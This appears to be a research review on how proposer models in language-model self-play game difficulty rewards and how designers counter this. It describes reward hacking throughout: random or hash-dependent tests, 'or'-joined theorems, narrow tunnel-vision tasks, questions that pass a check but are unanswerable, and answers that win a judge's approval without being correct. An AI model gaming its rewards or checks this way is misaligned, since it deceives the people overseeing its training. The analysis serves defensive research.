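The simplest defense is to drop any task that the model never solves. Rahman and colleagues did this before training, and DAPO does it during training. This saves computation and removes inactive wrong keys. In *DE-Venus*, a system for training with fewer examples, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that one filter based on the model's attempts removed 28% of a medical data set and kept performance within 1.9 points of that achieved with the full set.

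But a filter like this is bad at telling broken tasks from hard ones. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a valid problem, it will fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time, and the filter will drop the problem. If it matches a wrong key 30% of the time, it will fail all 16 only 0.3% of the time. So the filter discards many valid hard problems and keeps almost all the wrong keys that the model often matches. This may explain why, in *Noisy Data is Destructive*, DAPO and another algorithm with such a filter did no better than GRPO when half the answers were wrong.

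A stricter filter would remove more broken tasks but also more valid ones. In the example with 1,000 problems, dropping all 145 with low pass rates would remove the 50 with wrong keys and the 95 that are truly hard. The designer would no longer reward wrong answers, but would have no hard problems left for the bonus. Filtering once before training also excludes problems that the model could have learned to solve later.

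It would be better to use a low pass rate as a reason to check a task. In the example, a reviewer would need to check 145 problems instead of 1,000, and about one in three of those 145 would be broken. The model's answers can help the reviewer decide which to check first. If most attempts agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong, while widely scattered answers suggest a hard or ambiguous problem. But a model can make the same mistake repeatedly, so a person or a more reliable solver needs to do the final check.

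Verifying answers again takes work, but in the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, it was the only remedy for wrong answer keys that succeeded, while changes to the algorithm failed. For programming tasks, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests in one collection removed about half of the expected reward for incorrect code. A designer could keep a task with a low pass rate in training but withhold its bonus until someone has checked it.

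## How does a model paid to write hard tasks earn the bonus cheaply?

A proposer can write tasks that get the wrong difficulty labels instead of searching for them. If its reward rises when the solver fails, ambiguity, randomness and length can raise the reward as much as real difficulty. The evidence on this kind of label manipulation is fairly direct, because researchers have trained language models as proposers and recorded what they wrote. However, the labels in these experiments are freshly measured pass rates, so we can learn little from them about labels that someone fixed in advance.

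### The proposer-solver loop

In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues had one model play both roles. For one of their three kinds of task, a round of training works as follows:

1. The proposer looks at a few earlier tasks and writes a new Python program and an input for it.
2. The system runs the program. If it finishes without an error, its output becomes the answer key.
3. The solver tries several times to predict the output from the program and the input.
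4. Python compares each answer with the key, which gives the solver's pass rate, s.
5. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns 1 − s, or nothing if s is 0 or 1. Training then updates the model on both roles.

The attraction is that nobody has to write the tasks or the answers, and that the tasks can get harder as the solver improves.

Later systems keep the same outline. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, a frozen copy of the latest solver attempts each proposed task eight times. The proposer gets no reward for a task that fails a validity check, for example because no program could verify whether the solver had finished it.

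### The most profitable chance of success

Suppose a task's true chance of success is p and the solver makes eight attempts. On average 1 − s equals 1 − p. But when all eight attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)⁸, the proposer gets 0 instead of 1. Its average reward is therefore

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

| True chance of success | Average reward for the proposer |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.13 |
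| 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 |

The reward peaks at about 0.65, when the solver's pass rate p is about 0.26. Harder tasks earn a higher reward if the solver succeeds at least once, but below 0.26 the risk that all eight attempts fail outweighs that gain. With n attempts, the peak is at p = 1 − n^(−1/(n − 1)), which is 0.17 for 16 attempts and 0.04 for 128. Using more attempts to measure the pass rate more precisely therefore pushes the proposer towards harder tasks, whether or not they are more useful.

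A genuine task with a 26% chance of success is reasonable to train on, because its p(1 − p) is 0.19, about three quarters of the maximum. But the proposer's reward depends only on p. If a task ignores the solver's answer and passes 26% of attempts at random, the proposer earns the same 0.65, and the solver has nothing to learn because no way of answering works better than any other. The random task also earns the proposer more over time. As the solver masters a genuine task, p rises and the reward falls, reaching 0.20 at p = 0.8, while the reward for the random task stays at 0.65.

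### Random tests and tunnel vision

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, worked out how a very capable proposer could exploit a reward like this. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't report a model that did what it describes. In their system, the proposer plants a bug in a real software project and weakens the tests to hide it, and the solver has to repair the code. The proposer gets −1 if the bug fails a set of checks, −0.8 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise. With eight attempts, this averages

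1 − 1.8 × (p + (1 − p)⁸)

which is a stretched version of the Absolute Zero reward and peaks at the same p. The harsher penalties don't change the most profitable difficulty.

A proposer that writes the tests could include one that passes at random 26% of the time. If the designer required each test to give the same result whenever it ran on the same code, the proposer could compute its "random" number from the text of the code, so that each different repair got a fixed but arbitrary result, and add an exception that lets the original code pass. If the designer no longer let the proposer write tests, the proposer could put the random failure in the software itself and scramble the code so thoroughly that the solver could not find it, and the solver's best response would be to do nothing.

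Running each test twice and comparing the results is a weak defense against the crudest version of this exploit, a test that passes at random. A test that passes 26% of the time gives the same result on both runs 62% of the time. With ten runs, the results all match only 5% of the time, but this takes five times as much computation as two runs.

The other strategy requires no control over the tests. Wei and colleagues call it tunnel vision: the proposer sticks to one narrow kind of task and adjusts a single setting to keep the solver at the pass rate that earns the most reward. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, the proposer can keep adding digits. It can also chain tasks together and require the solver to get all of them right. If the solver gets each task right half the time, independently, it has a 25% chance of passing a chain of two. To keep that chance near 25%, the proposer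 needs six tasks once the solver improves to 80% per task, and thirteen at 90%. The proposer keeps earning nearly the maximum while the solver practices only a small part of what the designer wanted it to learn.

Making tasks longer is easier to defend than making them random, because long tasks can be worth learning. *Explorer-Zero* expects its proposer to write longer sequences of subtasks as the solver improves, and counts this as a sign that the curriculum is working. The pass rate is the same whether the tasks are useful or merely long, so a designer has to look at the tasks to tell which they are.

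Chen and Li (2026) raise a similar worry in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They model theorems as a network in which two theorems are linked if every prover under consideration succeeds about equally often on both. They prove that if the network is well enough connected, the number of provable theorems grows exponentially even when the proposer moves at random between neighbors. But those theorems could all be variations on one idea, such as increasingly complicated arithmetic. Chen and Li therefore suggest also counting the theorems within a few steps of those the prover can already prove. This count is much lower for a prover whose six theorems are clustered together than for one whose six are spread across the network. They mention two earlier systems that had this problem in practice. Minimo's proposer wrote longer conjectures instead of deeper ones,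 and STP needed filters to remove inelegant conjectures.

Wei and colleagues doubt that a proposer would find the best strategies unless it understood its own situation. This is only partly reassuring, because reinforcement learning doesn't require understanding. If the proposer occasionally writes an unpredictable task by accident and gets a higher reward for it, training makes such tasks more common. They advise basing the proposer's tasks on large amounts of real code and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions.

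### Theorems joined by "or"

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed record of a proposer gaming its reward. The goal was for a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems in Lean. For each theorem that the solver hadn't yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related theorem as a stepping stone. The solver attempted each original and proposed theorem eight times, and Lean checked the proofs. The proposer's difficulty reward was 1 − s, where s is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeeded. The reward was zero if every attempt failed or if the new theorem was among the easiest 30% in its batch.

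A third copy of the model, called the Guide, judged the quality of each stepping stone. It rated relevance to the target from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if the theorem had unnecessary premises and 0 if it didn't. The quality score was

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

or zero if that came out negative or if complexity was 3 or 4. The proposer's total reward was the quality score times the difficulty reward. A directly useful theorem (relevance 4) with a plain conclusion and no spare premises scored 7. A tangle of unrelated alternatives scored 0, however hard it was.

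When the researchers removed the Guide and left only the difficulty reward, the proposer's theorems degenerated. The share whose conclusions were made of statements joined by "or" rose to nearly 100%, compared with less than 10% in the target set, and the average conclusion grew to almost ten times the length of those in the target set. Joining statements with "or" probably earns the reward because the combined statement is true if any part of it is, so the theorem stays provable while the solver has to work out which part to prove. From one target about the sides of a triangle, the proposer trained with the Guide wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, a step that a proof of the target needs, while the proposer without the Guide wrote a convoluted string of alternatives.

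The damage to the solver was much smaller than the damage to the theorems. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of target theorems proved so far and extended it to estimate where each version would level off.

| Version | Share of target theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Proposer with Guide | Levels off at 67.1% |
| Proposer without Guide | Levels off at 65.5% |
| Proposer never trained | Below both, but above ordinary training |
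| No Guide, and proposer never sees the targets | No better than ordinary training |
| Ordinary training, with no proposer | Levels off 7% below the version with the Guide |

The gap of 1.6 points between the first two rows is uncertain. When the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the estimate for their main run had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If both estimates are that uncertain, their difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points, as large as the gap. The version with the Guide was ahead throughout the run, which makes a real difference more likely. The gap might also grow in a longer run, because the proposer began producing its degenerate theorems in large numbers only after about 4 million generations (attempts by the models to write a theorem or a proof).

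Training the proposer on the difficulty reward alone still worked better than not training it, because the reward kept the theorems hard even though the proposer gamed it. The untrained proposer kept writing the same sorts of theorem, which soon became too easy for the solver to learn from.

The fourth row is more worrying. The researchers asked the proposer for any interesting theorem, showed it no target, and rewarded it only for difficulty. It earned its bonus by producing many theorems that were hard but provable, but training on them did not improve results on the targets. The version without the Guide probably avoided this problem because its prompt still tied each new theorem to something worth proving.

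The difficulty reward can also fail without anyone exploiting it. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with a different algorithm, its eight attempts at each theorem became nearly identical, so they tended to all succeed or all fail. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it had almost no signal to learn from, and the solver did no better than it had without a proposer.

### When nothing checks the tasks

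In Lean, a proposer can't earn the bonus with a garbled theorem, because it won't compile, or with a false one, because it has no proof. Most fields lack this protection. For tasks in ordinary programming languages, the designer has to add a check.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write short Python programs and predict their output. They compared training with and without a check that let a task into the training pool only if its program ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without the check, any task in the right format got in. They also varied the solver's reward, which was either for matching the program's true output or for agreeing with the solver's other 15 attempts at the same task, right or wrong.

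They repeated the experiment in a very simple language they had designed, to separate the effects of training from the quirks of Python. The language has 15 operations on two whole-number variables, and every valid expression produces one whole number, so the output can't be ambiguous.

| Solver's reward | Check on tasks | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 0.14 | 0.53 |
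| True output | Yes | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | Yes | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| True output | No | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Agreement | No | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

The ranges cover two versions of the proposer's reward: one measured the pass rate against the true output, and the other against whatever output the proposer claimed. The tests in the simple language had only 150 questions, so differences of less than about 0.1 on those tests could be due to chance.

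Without the check, training in Python left the model far worse than it started, in two different ways. When the solver was rewarded for giving the true output, the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output depended on Python's random hashing, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects. This is close to the random test that Wei and colleagues had described in theory. The proposer's reward was 1 − s, as Pu and colleagues define it, with no exception for tasks that the solver never gets right, so an unpredictable program could earn the full amount. This made the reward easier to exploit than the one in Absolute Zero.

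When the solver was rewarded for agreement, it learned to give the same answer every time. Within about 200 steps, its reward was close to the maximum and its accuracy was close to zero. Accuracy fell the same way in the simple language, so the decline had little to do with Python.

Pu and colleagues also report that, paradoxically, the Python solver rewarded for agreement collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward depended on the true output than when it depended on the proposer's own claims. They suggest that a proposer rewarded based on the true output writes cleaner tasks, which make it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. The final results in the simple language don't fit this well. There, the solver's accuracy was 0.38 when the proposer's reward depended on the true output and 0.18 when it depended on the proposer's claims.

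### How leaky can the check be?

A real check will miss some bad tasks, so Pu and colleagues varied the share of failing tasks that the check let through. In these runs, the solver earned its reward for agreement and the proposer used its own claimed outputs.

With a strict check, accuracy late in training was 0.674. Letting through 5% of failing tasks hardly changed it (0.668), although the gap between the solver's training reward and its true accuracy had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 0.651 when 20% of failing tasks got through, but it fell to 0.004 at 40%.

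A designer who watched only the average over a broader mix of tests would have missed most of the collapse on the task that the model was practicing. When the check let through 40%, that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. It fell below the starting value only when the check let through 70%.

The share of bad tasks in the pool depends on both these percentages and how often the proposer writes bad tasks. If half of all proposals are bad and the check lets through 20% of those, about 17% of the accepted tasks are bad. If nine in ten proposals are bad, the same 20% rate makes nearly two thirds of the accepted tasks bad. Training can change how often the proposer writes bad tasks, so the safe level can change too.

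In another run, the researchers kept the check strict for 150 steps and then let through 5%. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that stayed strict. They conclude that relaxing the check doesn't help even after the model has stabilized. But a run that let through 5% from the beginning ended at 0.668, so some of the loss may be ordinary variation between runs.

Leaving out the check does not always ruin the model. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to answer questions by searching a large collection of documents. The proposer starts from a known answer, searches for facts about it, and writes a question that should lead back to it. It earns 1 − s, again with no exception for questions the solver never answers. Lu and colleagues note that a proposer can easily hack this game by writing questions that don't match their answers. To prevent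 this, they give the solver the documents the proposer found and keep the question only if the solver can then answer it.

| | General questions | Questions needing several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Trained without the check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Trained with the check | 58.5 | 38.2 |

Without the check, the model learned almost nothing. It didn't get worse, probably because the answers were real ones from existing question sets, so a bad question mostly wasted the solver's attempts.

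### Do checks matter more than rewards?

Pu and colleagues conclude that researchers have wrongly concentrated on the reward, and recommend working first on what gets into the training pool. In their experiments, a strict check on what entered the pool kept training stable under every reward they tried. In Python, training without the check was unstable whichever reward they used.

Bailey and colleagues' results seem to support this order. Removing the Guide, which is part of the reward, lowered the estimated final result by 1.6 points, while removing the check in Python reduced accuracy from about 0.7 to almost nothing. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so the sizes of the effects aren't comparable, but the difference is so large that this may not matter. Lean also gave Bailey and colleagues a strict check in every run. Nobody has tested a quality judge as a replacement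 for a check, and Pu and colleagues say the two could work together.

Results in the simple language weaken the claim, however. With no check, rewarding the solver for the true output instead of agreement raised accuracy from 0.18–0.38 to 0.50–0.58, close to its starting level. The better reward alone prevented the collapse there but did not produce clear learning.

A study of formal verification, which proves mathematically that code meets its specification for every possible input, supports the same conclusion. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) had a proposer write specifications and a solver write programs in the language Rust, along with proofs that a tool called Verus could check. When they stopped checking the solutions and trained on all of them, the share of problems that the solver got right at the first attempt fell by 52–55% on three benchmarks.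 The solver's performance did not fall when they instead stopped checking that the specifications were well formed, because no attempt at an invalid specification could pass Verus and enter the training data. However, more than half of the specifications were invalid, so the system needed 2.1 times as much computation for its attempts.

Checking tasks is therefore essential when a broken task can still produce a reward, as in Python. If the verifier rejects every attempt at a broken task, checking only saves computation. Pu and colleagues' rule holds for the first kind of system, which is probably more common.

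A check also doesn't guarantee progress. Every theorem that trained Bailey and colleagues' solver had passed Lean, but the ones from the proposer that never saw a target were useless. In Pu and colleagues' strict runs, the solver eventually stopped improving because fewer than 1% of the proposer's late tasks were both valid and suitably difficult. Those runs were also fairly short. They involved roughly 0.9 million generations, going by their settings, while the theorems joined by "or" took over only after about 4 million. A check may look sufficient partly because the proposer hasn't had time to find valid tasks that are hard for pointless reasons.

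### Exploiting the checks and the judges

The proposer can also exploit a check or a judge. Lu and colleagues describe a question that gets past their check. After looking up five biographies, the proposer can ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The solver answers easily when it is given those five biographies, so the question passes. But the question has no sensible answer when the solver has to search the whole collection, so the solver fails and the proposer earns the reward.

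To fix this, Lu and colleagues mix unrelated documents into the check, so that a vague question no longer has an obvious answer. With four such documents, the scores rose to 60.0 on general questions and 41.6 on those needing several steps. With seven, they fell to 57.8 and 35.9, a drop the researchers attribute to the solver getting confused and making the check unreliable. The results vary enough that four may not be the best number in general.

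Formal verification also leaves gaps. Verus never accepts a program that breaks its specification, but the specification may be wrong. If it requires only that the output be a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Verus can also reject a correct program because it fails to confirm the proof. A proposer rewarded for difficulty could gain by writing specifications that Verus handles badly, since they would look hard. Wilf and colleagues' proposer had no such incentive, because they prompted it with examples and never trained it on a reward.

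Language-model judges are probably the easiest to fool. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems and was rewarded by a judge that had no answer key. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When the researchers instead rewarded answers that matched the key, approval hardly changed and accuracy rose by 3 points. The judge marked answers rather than tasks, but a proposer could learn to win a judge's approval in the same way.

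Bailey and colleagues' Guide seems to have worked. Its average score stayed high throughout the run, and the solver kept improving. But the researchers had already watched a long test run, noted the faults in the proposer's theorems, and instructed the Guide to penalize them. Its rubric specifically penalizes conclusions with several "or" clauses, so it is unsurprising that such theorems stayed rare. The experiment doesn't show whether the Guide would catch a trick that nobody had seen. Bailey and colleagues expect the hardest problems to need a Guide that learns during training.

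*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) does something similar. It scores each task with a probe, a small model that uses the task generator's internal activity to predict how useful the task will be for training. When the probe gives a task a high score and the solver then fails it, the task is used as a negative example when training the next probe.

Ordinary software can sometimes replace the judge. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes optimization problems, and a conventional optimization program tries to solve each one. The proposer earns nothing for a problem with no valid solution, and its reward is capped if its own code gets a different answer from the program's. Otherwise, the reward depends on how informative the problem's structure is. This worked better than a reward based on the solver's pass rate. Such software is also harder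 to manipulate than a language model, but only some fields have it.

### How much does the difficulty reward add?

In an experiment separate from their theory, Wei and colleagues tested what the difficulty reward contributes. One proposer got the full reward, and another got 1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any that didn't, whatever the solver's pass rate. The full reward had only a slight advantage, which they call largely negligible.

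They suggest that the proposer can learn little about writing better bugs from a single noisy number. The average reward is also fairly flat near its peak. Under the Absolute Zero formula, any chance of success between 0.15 and 0.40 gives an average reward of at least 0.57, against a maximum of 0.65. The proposer's instructions made a clearer difference. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Asking it to remove large pieces of code, or to undo past changes to the project, gave better results.

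Results from two other systems are similarly modest. *CompassPlay* compared the Absolute Zero difficulty reward with training the solver alone. The reward raised average coding accuracy from 55.0% to 56.9%, while mathematics accuracy was 47.7% with it and 48.0% without. The solver-only figures come from one run, so the coding gain is uncertain too. Wilf and colleagues showed their proposer how hard its example problems had been and asked for new ones at a given level. Removing the difficulty labels lowered scores by 5.6% on average. Using the same examples throughout, which made the new problems less varied, lowered them by 10.6%. Their proposer also had little control over difficulty. The solver passed 36% of the problems written as "hard" and 55% of those written as "easy", with a wide overlap between the two.

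In a short run, rewarding the proposer only for task validity may sacrifice little, and it removes the incentive to make tasks artificially hard. The theorem-proving results suggest that it sacrifices more in longer runs, where a proposer that never adapts runs out of tasks the solver can still learn from. Wei and colleagues' simpler reward partly avoided this problem because the proposer and solver were the same model, so the proposer kept changing as the solver learned.

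## Can the bonus be tied to something better than difficulty?

Designers reward difficulty as a proxy for how much a task teaches the solver, but a proposer can make a task harder without making it more instructive. Researchers have therefore looked for rewards that track learning more closely. Some of the evidence comes from language models in self-play. The rest comes from agents in simulated rooms and mazes, where the mechanism is related but no language model writes the tasks.

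One way to compare these rewards is by how much each gives a proposer for a task that passes half of all attempts at random. The proposer should get nothing, because the solver can't learn anything from such a task.

### Aiming for 50% success

The simplest alternative favors tasks that the solver gets right about half the time. R-Zero, a self-play system from 2025, has no answer key, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If a share p of the solver's answers agree with it, the proposer earns

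min(p, 1 − p)

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward peaks when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when all the answers agree.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) reports that R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's scores by 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning. When Wei, Ding and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves for *Learning What to Practice* (2026), the same model's average mathematics score rose from 53.0 to 60.6.

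Targeting a 50% success rate did not help in Absolute Zero. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) replaced Absolute Zero's reward of 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, with 1 − 2|s − 0.5|. The new reward is twice R-Zero's, except that s is measured against a real answer key. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%, and the researchers concluded that R-Zero's gains must come from other parts of its system.

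That is plausible, because R-Zero's gains were measured against an untrained model, not against the same system with a different reward. In Wei, Ding and colleagues' comparison, Absolute Zero averaged 59.8 on the same mathematics tests, less than a point behind R-Zero. But a 2% drop is small, and Chae and colleagues tested only one self-play system, so the 50% target may still suit other systems.

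Targeting a 50% pass rate doesn't stop a proposer from exploiting randomness. The proposer would write random tasks that 50% of attempts pass, instead of about 26% as under Absolute Zero's reward.

R-Zero's version also rewards ambiguity. If a question has two reasonable readings and the solver's answers split evenly between them, the proposer earns the maximum reward. The more common answer then becomes the answer key for training, even if it is wrong. Selvendran and Zhang note that the accuracy of R-Zero's answer keys fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds, and that the model got worse after the third.

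Wei, Ding and colleagues keep R-Zero's reward but drop any question whose two leading answers have similar support. For example, if the leading answer needs twice as many votes as the next, the filter drops a question with a 5–4 split but keeps one where one answer gets five votes and five others get one each. This removes many questions that can be read two ways, but not those on which the solver usually makes the same mistake.

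### Expected improvement

A related score is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. Decugis and colleagues showed that this is also how much a task influences the model under a flat reward. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to use it. The agent needs some successes to learn from, and p is how often it gets one. The room left for improvement is 1 − p, so their product roughly estimates the expected improvement.

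They tested the score on agents that navigate simulated rooms and mazes. Their method generates thousands of random layouts, called levels, lets the agent try them, and trains it on those with the highest p(1 − p). It beat the existing methods in all four settings, although most methods did about equally well on one set of hand-designed mazes.

Leaving out levels that the agent always or never solved accounted for only part of the benefit. Treating the remaining levels alike still beat the older methods in both settings where the researchers tried it, but by a smaller margin than p(1 − p) did. Moving the peak from p = 0.5 to 0.6 helped slightly in one setting, and moving it to 0.99 gave poor results.

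The formula p(1 − p) is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, so a fair coin flip gets the highest possible score. Rutherford and colleagues avoided this problem by using only environments without randomness. Their levels also came from a random generator that wasn't trained to maximize a reward. A trained proposer could increase its reward by adding randomness.

Another weakness is that p(1 − p) depends only on whether the agent eventually succeeds. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, added keys and locked doors to mazes. In most of the random mazes the agent could ignore them, but in a few it had to fetch the key first. Training on levels with a high p(1 − p) worked poorly in these mazes. The researchers suggest that the final outcome may provide too little information when a few levels need a much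 more complex strategy.

### Regret

Regret is the gap between the best achievable result on a task and the agent's own result:

regret = best achievable score − agent's score

Regret is the gap between the agent's result and the best achievable result. It is zero on an impossible task because no agent could do better. It is also zero on the random task if even the best possible solver would pass only half the time. Tying the bonus to regret would therefore remove both exploits if designers could measure it, but they rarely know the best achievable result on a new task.

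Researchers in automatic environment design, which generates training levels to suit an agent, have therefore relied on estimates. One common estimate is the agent's best score so far on a level minus the score it predicted. Another is the average amount by which results exceeded the agent's predictions, ignoring shortfalls.

Rutherford and colleagues found that these estimates followed the agent's success rate more closely than its regret. The table shows the levels that different methods selected in a simulated robot-navigation task, averaged over training.

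| Method of choosing levels | Average success rate | Average p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 69% | 0.01 |
| Regret estimates (four versions) | 84–97% | 0.01–0.02 |
| Highest p(1 − p) | 59% | 0.22 |

By this measure, the levels selected using the regret estimates were hardly more instructive than random ones. The selection seems to have excluded impossible levels but kept many that the agent had already mastered. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) cites these findings as its reason for adopting p(1 − p).

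The problem was with the estimates of regret more than with regret itself. In the same navigation task, Rutherford and colleagues also tried a score of 1 − p on levels they knew to be solvable, which is close to true regret. This was the only method that matched p(1 − p) on both of their tests. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same score did poorly because it gave impossible levels the highest scores.

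Mead and colleagues explain that the two usual estimates favor easy levels because both give high scores only when the agent does well at least some of the time. Their replacement takes the agent's most optimistic estimate of its result during an attempt and subtracts the actual result, so it favors levels where the agent does worse than it expected. In the mazes with keys, a training method that had done extremely badly with the old estimates did well with this one.

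The new estimate can make an impossible level look promising if the agent overestimates its chances. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, but this also excludes levels that are possible but very hard.

Even exact regret can misdirect training. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes T-shaped mazes with a goal at one end of the crossbar. The agent can't see which end has the goal, and it earns 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. It can only guess, so it averages 0, while the best strategy for each maze earns 1. The regret therefore stays at 1 however long the agent trains. Ordinary mazes have a regret of at most 0.9, so a generator that maximizes regret keeps producing T-shaped mazes, and the agent never practices ordinary ones.

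Whether regret rewards a random task therefore depends on what counts as "achievable". Nobody can beat 50% on a coin flip without knowing how the coin will land, but someone who knows will always win. Beukman and colleagues solve this by settling the agent's behavior on the highest-regret levels, holding it fixed there, and then training on the rest.

*Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) applies regret to language models. It counts the best achievable result as 1 if the solver has succeeded at least once and 0 otherwise, then subtracts the success rate. If two of eight attempts succeed, the regret is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. This formula is the same as the Absolute Zero reward, so the random task would earn just as much.

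Their system still has a protection that Absolute Zero lacks. A fixed program writes the problems, and the training method adjusts only its settings, such as how many numbers an arithmetic puzzle contains. The method might choose unhelpful settings, but it can't invent an ambiguous puzzle to raise its score. In long runs on one type of puzzle, the method reached 71.8, compared with 33.3 for the baselines.

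### The noisy television

Researchers studying curious agents ran into the problem of random tasks decades ago. These agents explore because they are rewarded for whatever they fail to predict. As an agent learns about its surroundings, its errors shrink and it moves on to something new. But *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes how a television showing white noise would attract such an agent, because the picture is always unpredictable and the reward never runs out.

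*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by putting a television in a simulated maze and letting the agent change the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. A random task can similarly distract a proposer that earns 1 − s, because the solver never gets better at the task and so the bonus doesn't shrink.

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed remedy was to reward errors that shrink over time:

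reward = error before learning − error after learning

Suppose an agent gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. Its prediction is off by 0.5 on every flip, so a reward for surprise gives it 0.5 per flip indefinitely, while a reward for improvement gives it nothing on average. If the agent instead starts with an error of 0.5 about a light switch and learns how the switch works, the reward for improvement adds up to 0.5 and then stops.

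Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, point out that improvement after a single update is a noisy measure. They train a second network to estimate the error that will remain once learning is complete, and reward the agent with the current error minus that estimate. In a small grid world with both learnable and random parts, their agent learned a more accurate model than agents rewarded for surprise or for visiting new places.

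A reward for improvement can still attract an agent to useless material. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a bonus that wouldn't keep an agent watching a television that flips between a few pictures, but could keep it watching forever if the pictures were always new. A reward for improvement has a similar weakness if the agent can learn each picture, and a proposer could exploit it by endlessly inventing arbitrary facts for the solver to memorize. To prevent this, the designer has to specify what the solver should get better at.

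### Disagreement among solvers

A question may look easy only because it suits one particular solver. Selvendran and Zhang therefore added a reward for disagreement among three solvers: two copies of a Qwen model that differ in how randomly they choose words, and a smaller Llama model. Each solver contributes the most common of its ten answers. The reward is the entropy of these three answers, a measure of how varied they are, divided by its maximum. It is 0 if all three agree, 0.58 if one differs, and 1 if all three differ. They add half of this value to R-Zero's reward.

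After one round, the average score on three sets of competition problems was 1.34 points higher than R-Zero's, but the score on GSM8K was 0.60 points lower. Calculating the reward tripled the GPU-hours. The round was run in addition to R-Zero's first round, so some of the gain may come from extra training.

Curiosity research uses disagreement among models to avoid rewarding noise, because models that predict the average outcome eventually agree about a coin flip. But solvers have to give a single answer, so they may all disagree about a question that has no single right answer, and ambiguous questions could then earn more than before. A question that only the weaker Llama model gets wrong also earns 0.58, although the main solver may have nothing to learn from it. The average disagreement reward rose from 0.61 to 0.72 during training, which could mean that the questions got better or that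 they got vaguer.

### Measuring what the solver learns

SOAR, a self-play method from 2026, measures learning directly. *CompassPlay* compares its own method with SOAR, using a reimplementation because no public code was available. Each round works as follows:

1. The proposer writes four groups of 64 problems.
2. The system trains a temporary copy of the solver on one group for ten steps.
3. It tests the copy on a reference set of hard problems, then discards it.
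4. It does this four times for each group and averages the results.
5. Every problem in the group earns the same reward:

reward = accuracy after training − accuracy before training

Random tasks and trivia that doesn't help with the reference problems should both earn nothing on average. A proposer could still write near copies of the reference problems if it learned what they were like. It could also hide worthless problems in a good group, since all 64 problems in a group earn the same reward.

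Direct measurement takes a lot of computation because each round needs 16 short training runs. Twenty rounds of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps of *CompassPlay* took 95, so each SOAR round needed more than ten times as much computation as a *CompassPlay* step. The reward was also coarse, with only two to four different values for 256 problems.

The solver trained with SOAR ended at 42.2% in coding and 33.2% in mathematics, below the untrained model's 46.6% and 40.5%. This is weak evidence against SOAR itself, since it comes from a single short run that differed from the original method in five ways.

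An approach that uses fewer resources is to measure how much a hint changes the solver's answer. In *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes a question and a hint, and earns more if the hint makes the solver's original answer less likely. The researchers expected the proposer to exploit this with long-winded hints and repetitive questions, so they penalized both. A misleading hint could also earn the reward, because it would also make the original answer less likely.

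### Gradient alignment

*CompassPlay* estimates the benefit of a task without training a copy of the solver. For any problem with a known solution, the system can calculate a gradient, which shows how to adjust the solver's parameters to make that solution more likely. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the task's gradient, g, and the average gradient for a set of reference problems, r:

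reward = (g · r) / (|g| |r|)

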